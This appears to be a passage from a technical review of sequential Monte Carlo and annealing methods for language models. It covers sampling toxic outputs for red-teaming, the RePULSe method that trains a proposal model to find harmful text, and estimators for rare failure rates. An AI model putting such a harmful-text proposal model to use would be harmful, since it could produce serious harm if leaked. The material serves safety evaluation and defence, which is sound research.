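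The researchers trained the twists with CTL on approximate positive samples, then measured how accurately each method sampled for different numbers of samples, K. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying text. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal became almost exact only when K was large. The twist-induced proposal was almost exact with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and adding resampling to it neither helped nor hurt.

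The gain at sampling time therefore came from the learned proposal, not from copying and dropping particles. The network's training target came from SMC theory, but once the network was trained, plain importance sampling worked just as well as SMC. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for long texts, because errors can't build up much over 10 tokens. Training took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or about five million draws, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who wants many samples.

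Training on such a target is also hard to start. The twists are close to 1 at first, so the sampler behaves like the base model. Until a sample passes the threshold, all the weights for positive samples are zero and the network receives no learning signal. The researchers avoided this in their other experiments by using the classifier's probability as the potential, which gives partial credit. A red team looking for a very rare failure may not have a graded score to guide the search.

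In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) tried to bring the base model closer to such a target. They used the same story model and raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power, so rejection sampling accepted 0.06% of samples. Their method samples with twisted SMC, fine-tunes the base model on the results, and learns new twists for the fine-tuned model. It also changes the potential to p0(s)φ(s)/p′(s), where p′ is the fine-tuned model, so that the target stays the same.

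Two rounds of moving the base model made the samples more toxic for a given number of particles. The KL divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round, but only to 7.02 in the second. A divergence of 7 is still large, because the proposal gives a typical target text about a thousandth of the probability it should have.

### When resampling helps

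Theoretical work in 2026 clarified when SMC needs many particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, studied SMC that draws its tokens from the base model. For texts of H tokens and N particles, they proved that

error ≤ √(H² C (D + 1) / N)

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target assign to the same event. C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token. D is an upper bound on how far the estimated distributions over partial texts are from the true ones, and is zero for perfect twists. For H = 100, C = 10 and perfect twists, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes ten million particles.

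Far fewer particles may be enough in practice, but Golowich and colleagues also proved that the number must grow at least as fast as √H, even with perfect twists. A method that uses the same twists to accept or reject each token needs only one particle. This fits the rare-event experiment, in which the twists were much more useful for choosing tokens than for sorting texts afterwards.

Learned twists are never perfect, however, and their errors remain in the output unless corrected. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, proved that guiding a single text with an imperfect twist function cannot reach arbitrary accuracy. SMC can, but the computation it needs depends on how badly the twists violate the recursion at each step. If the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation grows polynomially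 with T instead of exponentially. This is because errors multiply across steps, so an error of 1% per step grows to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, while an error of 10% grows to a factor of almost 14,000. Resampling is therefore most useful when the twists are good but imperfect and the text is long, a case the 10-token experiment did not test.

More accurate sampling does not always produce better answers. On MATH500, Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 particles beat choosing the best of 32 complete answers on most problems. But models with less accurate estimates of future reward often answered more problems correctly. The theory predicted sampling error well in controlled tests, so the mismatch suggests that sampling error is not the main factor in success on these problems.

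### Uses in reasoning and constrained text

Other researchers have applied SMC where a partial text gives useful clues about the outcome. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Feng, Kong and colleagues estimated the expected future reward of partial solutions, so people didn't need to label each step. They acknowledge that generation slows down because reasoning steps vary in length and particles have to wait for one another.

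In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) let users specify constraints for tasks such as writing Python code or designing molecules. Small open models steered this way outperformed models more than eight times their size. The researchers traced the improvement to approximating the posterior more closely, which is better evidence for the sampling view than a higher task score alone.

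Twists can also be obtained without CTL. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes hand-designed twists that reward a partial sentence for containing words typical of the grammatical construction a learner is practising. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) derives the optimal twists for the sharpened base model that Karan and Du sampled from. It also shows that an existing sampler for the sharpened model approximates these twists by trying out continuations.

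Such trial continuations are accurate but slow. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) replaces them with a network trained contrastively to predict the twist in one pass. It also extends the approach from the left-to-right models of the 2024 paper to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise.

### RePULSe

The most direct safety application is *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (October 2025), by Zhao, Brekelmans, Aidan Li and Grosse. Makhzani was not involved. The paper's method, RePULSe, addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training makes bad outputs rarer, the model gets fewer chances to unlearn them.

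RePULSe trains a second model, the proposal, to find these outputs. The proposal's target is the main model's current distribution multiplied by exp(−βr(s)), which favours low-reward texts that the main model is still relatively likely to write. A modified form of CTL trains the proposal, and importance weights correct its samples. The main model then learns from the usual reward and from an extra term that lowers the probability of the bad samples. RePULSe does not use resampling, but it keeps the part of the 2024 method that mattered most in the rare-event experiment.

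The team first used a two-token task in which they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs. Standard reinforcement learning reduced it quickly and then levelled off, while RePULSe continued to reduce it at almost the same average reward. They then trained larger models on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts:

| Main model | Maximum length | Reward that counts as bad |
|---|---|---|
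| SmolLM-135M-Instruct | 20 tokens | below −5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 100 tokens | below −7 |

In both settings, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward (minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs. With the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of its samples for the proposal, so it updated the main model only half as often. Models trained with RePULSe also appeared more resistant to automated adversarial attacks.

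These results depend on the main model having little left to gain from ordinary training. The researchers chose strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge with limited computing power. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell well behind ordinary methods that had twice as many updates. The researchers expect RePULSe to overtake those methods given enough computing power, but did not test this in the larger settings. A well-trained model may also produce too few bad outputs for the proposal to learn much from, the same problem that thresholds caused in the 2024 experiment.

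Another limitation is that the same reward model guided training and decided which outputs counted as bad, so the main comparison cannot reveal harmful texts that the reward model scores too highly. The proposal model is also trained to write undesirable text, and the researchers warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone stole or leaked it.

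## Measuring how close a model comes to its target

Reward scores and attack tests show how a steered model behaves, but not how far its outputs are from the target distribution σ. The two KL divergences between the model q and σ measure that distance:

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log q(s) − log (p0(s)φ(s))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log (p0(s)φ(s)) − log q(s)] − log Z

Everything inside the brackets is easy to compute for a given text, but log Z is not, because Z sums over every possible text. KL(σ‖q) also requires samples from the target. Ranking two models does not require log Z, since it cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other, but measuring how close either model is to the target does.

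Makhzani had already worked on this problem with Grosse, Brekelmans and others, using generative models of images. In those models, the unknown sum is over latent codes instead of texts.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Importance sampling estimates Z badly when the proposal and the target differ greatly, because almost no samples land where the target has its probability. Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which the statistician Radford Neal published in 2001, replaces the one large jump with many small ones. For a generative model with prior p(z) and an image x, the intermediate distributions are proportional to

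p(z) p(x|z)^β

where β rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). Each run goes as follows:

1. Draw a code from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise β slightly, and multiply the weight by the ratio of the code's new unnormalised probability to its old one.
3. Adjust the code with a random move that leaves the new distribution unchanged, such as a Metropolis–Hastings step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

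The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm tends to be too low, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The logarithm rarely overestimates log Z by much, since the chance of exceeding it by more than b is below e⁻ᵇ, or 0.7% for b = 5. Large underestimates can be common, because an estimate of Z from ordinary draws is zero whenever none of them meets a rare condition.

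In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) added an upper bound. They explain that this is harder because a lower bound only requires finding regions of high probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there are no other such regions. Their method starts from an exact posterior sample and runs the annealing backwards to the prior. The weights then give an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so the resulting estimate of log Z is too high on average.

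The exact sample comes from simulation. The model draws a code from its prior and generates an image from it, so the code is an exact posterior sample for that image. Real images have no such code, so a test on simulated data gives only a rough indication of accuracy on real data. When the two bounds agree to within about one nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), log Z is known well enough for most purposes. Researchers often check an estimate by comparing several algorithms, but Grosse and colleagues warn that very different algorithms can agree closely on a value that is far from correct.

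### Rate–distortion curves

*Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) uses annealing to compare image generators. The usual measure, log-likelihood, reflects how well a model could compress images losslessly, and a model with serious faults can still score well on it. A model that produces garbage 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like a good model scores at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below the good model.

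A rate–distortion curve shows how accurately a model can reconstruct an image from a given amount of information. The distortion d is the squared error between the image x and its reconstruction f(z). The rate is KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)), the information needed to specify the code. For each β, the best trade-off between them is

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−βd(x, f(z)))

This has the same form as the RLHF target, with the prior over codes as the base model and negative distortion as the reward. AIS passes through these same distributions as β rises, so one set of runs gives the whole curve with about as much computation as a single log-likelihood estimate.

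On MNIST, variational autoencoders with longer codes reconstructed images better at high rates but worse at low rates, while GANs with longer codes improved at high rates without getting worse at low ones. The researchers attribute the variational autoencoders' worse results at low rates to holes in code space, which Makhzani had designed the adversarial autoencoder to avoid. The adversarial autoencoder did slightly better than variational autoencoders at low rates and slightly worse at high rates. This is firmer evidence than the plots in his 2015 paper, but it shows only a modest benefit.

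The curves revealed the garbage-producing model at low rates, where log-likelihood had barely changed. They were less reliable on blur, which improved a model's low-rate score because a blurry image can have a smaller squared error than a sharp but wrong one. With bidirectional Monte Carlo, the largest gap between bounds was 0.537 nats for the two kinds of autoencoder and 3.724 nats for GANs. Estimation error was therefore small, but the choice of distortion still mattered.

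### Mutual information

Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, applied the same tools to another measure. Makhzani was the senior author of this paper, a shorter version of which appeared in 2022. Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(x; z) = E[log (p(x, z) / (p(x)p(z)))]

The mutual information between a generator's code and its image is zero if the generator ignores the code. It is log 10, or 2.3 nats, if the code selects one of ten equally likely and clearly different images. Calculating it requires log p(x), which is another log Z because it involves a sum over every code.

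A simple lower bound on mutual information mixes the code that produced an image with K − 1 codes from a proposal and measures how well the importance weights identify the true code. Identifying one code among K provides at most log K nats, so K samples can raise the one-sample bound by at most that much. Closing a gap of G nats therefore takes at least eᴳ samples.

Annealing avoids this limit. With T steps and idealised moves, the gap between its upper and lower bounds is

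(1/T) [KL(posterior‖start) + KL(start‖posterior)]

so doubling the number of steps halves the gap. The table compares the two approaches on images that the models generated themselves. Each entry gives the lower and upper bounds in nats, starting from a learned proposal. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Model | Importance weighting, 1 million samples | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST autoencoder, 10-number code | 34.10 to 34.22 | 34.21 to 34.21 |
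| MNIST autoencoder, 100-number code | 58.35 to 83.39 | 80.77 to 80.80 |
| MNIST GAN, 100-number code | 16.98 to 58.04 | 26.53 to 26.54 |
| CIFAR-10 GAN, 100-number code | 33.81 to 5,271.56 | 479.27 to 484.84 |

For the CIFAR-10 GAN, a million samples raised the lower bound from 20.00 to 33.81, an increase of almost exactly log K, the maximum possible. Brekelmans and colleagues calculate that matching annealing's lower bound would take at least e⁴⁶⁰ samples, or about 10²⁰⁰. Annealing used 48 parallel runs of 30,000 steps on MNIST and 12 runs of 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The steps in each run must happen one after another, whereas a computer can draw independent samples in parallel. Annealing also requires a formula for the probability of an image given its code, which many applications lack.

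### Bidirectional bounds for text

For language models, Zhao and colleagues replaced annealing with SMC, whose intermediate distributions cover longer and longer partial texts. An ordinary run with K particles estimates Z by averaging the weights at each position and multiplying the averages:

Ẑ = ∏ₜ (1/K) Σₖ wₜᵏ

The estimate Ẑ is unbiased, so the average of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z. Grosse and colleagues had obtained an upper bound by running SMC backwards. The 2024 paper runs it forwards with one exact target sample among the K particles. At each position, one particle takes the exact sample's next token and the other K − 1 draw theirs from the proposal. Resampling always keeps one copy of the exact sample and may make more if its weight is high. In these runs, the average of log Ẑ is an upper bound on log Z.

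To see why, let S be the full record of a run, including every token and every resampling choice. Let Q(S) be its probability in an ordinary run and R(S) its probability in a run that retains an exact sample. Most factors cancel in the ratio of the two, leaving

R(S)/Q(S) = Ẑ(S)/Z

Runs with an exact sample are thus like ordinary runs reweighted towards high estimates. Taking logarithms and averaging over each kind of run gives

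E_Q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(Q‖R)

E_R[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(R‖Q)

KL divergences are never negative, so log Z lies between the two averages. The gap between the averages is also at least as large as the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target, so it puts an upper limit on the sampler's error. This holds because the output is a text picked from the final particles, which is only part of the record S, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence. The rare-event experiment measured accuracy with these bounds.

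The two-token example shows the simplest case. The decoder that forces y at the second step writes Ay with probability 0.8 and By with probability 0.2. Their importance weights are 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 and 0.10/0.2 = 0.5. With one sample, the bounds are the average log weight under the decoder and under the target:

- Lower bound: 0.8 log 0.05 + 0.2 log 0.5 = −2.54
- True value: log 0.14 = −1.97
- Upper bound: (2/7) log 0.05 + (5/7) log 0.5 = −1.35

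For this decoder, the lower bound is 0.57 below the true value and the upper bound is 0.62 above it. These gaps equal KL(q‖σ) and KL(σ‖q), respectively. Averaging the weights of two samples narrows the bounds to −2.36 and −1.60, and averaging ten narrows them to −2.06 and −1.88.

### How one divergence can hide lost variety

A model that always writes By has a KL(q‖σ) of log(7/5), or 0.34. On this measure alone, it ranks above the decoder, which scores 0.57 even though it writes both Ay and By. But the model's KL(σ‖q) is infinite, because it never writes Ay, which makes up 29% of the target. A red team using this model would never see that kind of failure.

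KL(q‖σ) averages only over texts the model writes, so a model can score fairly well by concentrating on a few likely texts. Researchers call this divergence mode-seeking. They call KL(σ‖q) mass-covering, because it averages over texts from the target and penalises whatever the model misses. Standard RLHF with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖σ). An evaluation that reports only this value can therefore fail to show that the model misses part of the target, which is the failure this training is most likely to cause.

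### Comparing training methods

Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences for six training methods on three tasks. Four learn twist functions, and they tested the proposals these functions induce, without resampling. The other two, PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG), train a proposal directly. DPG minimises KL(σ‖q) by making samples from the target more likely under the proposal.

- Toxicity: the TinyStories model continues the prompt from the rare-event experiment, and the potential is a classifier's probability that the story is toxic.
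- Sentiment: GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this", and the potential is a classifier's probability of a one-star review.
- Infilling: the TinyStories model writes 15 tokens to fit before a given 10-token ending, and the results are averages over 2,000 endings.

For toxicity and sentiment, the methods trained on approximate target samples, and rejection sampling provided exact samples for evaluation. For infilling, exact samples were also available for training. Each cell gives KL(q‖σ), then KL(σ‖q), and lower values are better.

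| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The toxicity results fit what each method minimises. PPO had the lowest KL(q‖σ), and CTL had the lowest KL(σ‖q), although DPG was close behind. On infilling, PPO beat CTL on KL(q‖σ) but did much worse on KL(σ‖q), as expected, because PPO can lose variety.

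A method's training objective only partly explains its results. On sentiment, PPO had the worst KL(q‖σ) of all six methods, even though it is trained to minimise this value. Its results also varied widely (±0.31). On infilling, DPG beat PPO on both measures, probably because DPG learned directly from exact target samples, whereas PPO learned only from its own samples. CTL also had exact samples, but it still had to approximate the negative samples that its training contrasts with them. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend DPG when exact samples are available and CTL when they are not.

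That advice is reasonable for these tasks, but the experiments give only limited support for a general ranking. The models were small and the outputs were short. For infilling, the researchers chose a network design that had worked especially well with DPG, which may have widened DPG's lead. PPO is also hard to compare fairly because it takes several training steps on each batch. The researchers gave every method the same number of samples, so PPO took four times as many steps, and they did not tune that number.

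The absolute values also show how close each method came to its target, which a ranking alone would not. CTL's 0.47 on sentiment means that it gives a typical target text about five-eighths of the probability it should have. No method came close on infilling, where even DPG's 4.90 means that it gives a typical target text less than a hundredth of the probability it should have.

### When no exact sample is available

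Both the upper bound and KL(σ‖q) require exact samples from the target, which are often unavailable. Rejection sampling needs a potential with a known maximum, which RLHF may lack, and it takes too long if the base model's outputs rarely score well. Infilling provides exact samples only for endings that the base model generated, not for a harmful ending chosen by a tester.

Using a lower bound on log Z in the formula for KL(q‖σ) gives a value that is too low on average. A sampler that misses a whole class of high-scoring texts underestimates Z, which makes the model look closer to the target than it is. Even an accurate measurement doesn't show whether the target is a good one, as in the case of the sad story that a classifier rated toxic.

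The problem is worst when Z is itself the quantity of interest, such as the base model's rate of harmful outputs. An upper bound on that rate requires a harmful text drawn with the right probability. A tester can get one by sampling until a failure appears, but the number of attempts already gives an estimate of the rate. For such targets, the two-sided bounds are more useful for checking a sampler than for finding out how often a model fails.

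Other researchers estimate how often random inputs trigger a particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared five estimators on eight kinds of input. On each of two small models, the two estimators that use importance sampling had the lowest average errors, between 2.2 and 3.3. A constant guess had average errors of 6.5 and 6.9.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero. A tester could easily mistake this underestimation, which also affects log Z, for evidence of safety. The paper also finds that a method based on the model's internal activations tends to overestimate rare events, which can cause false alarms. It instead proposes dividing the event into stages of increasing score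 and multiplying the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. If a tenth of samples pass each stage, nine stages can reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.
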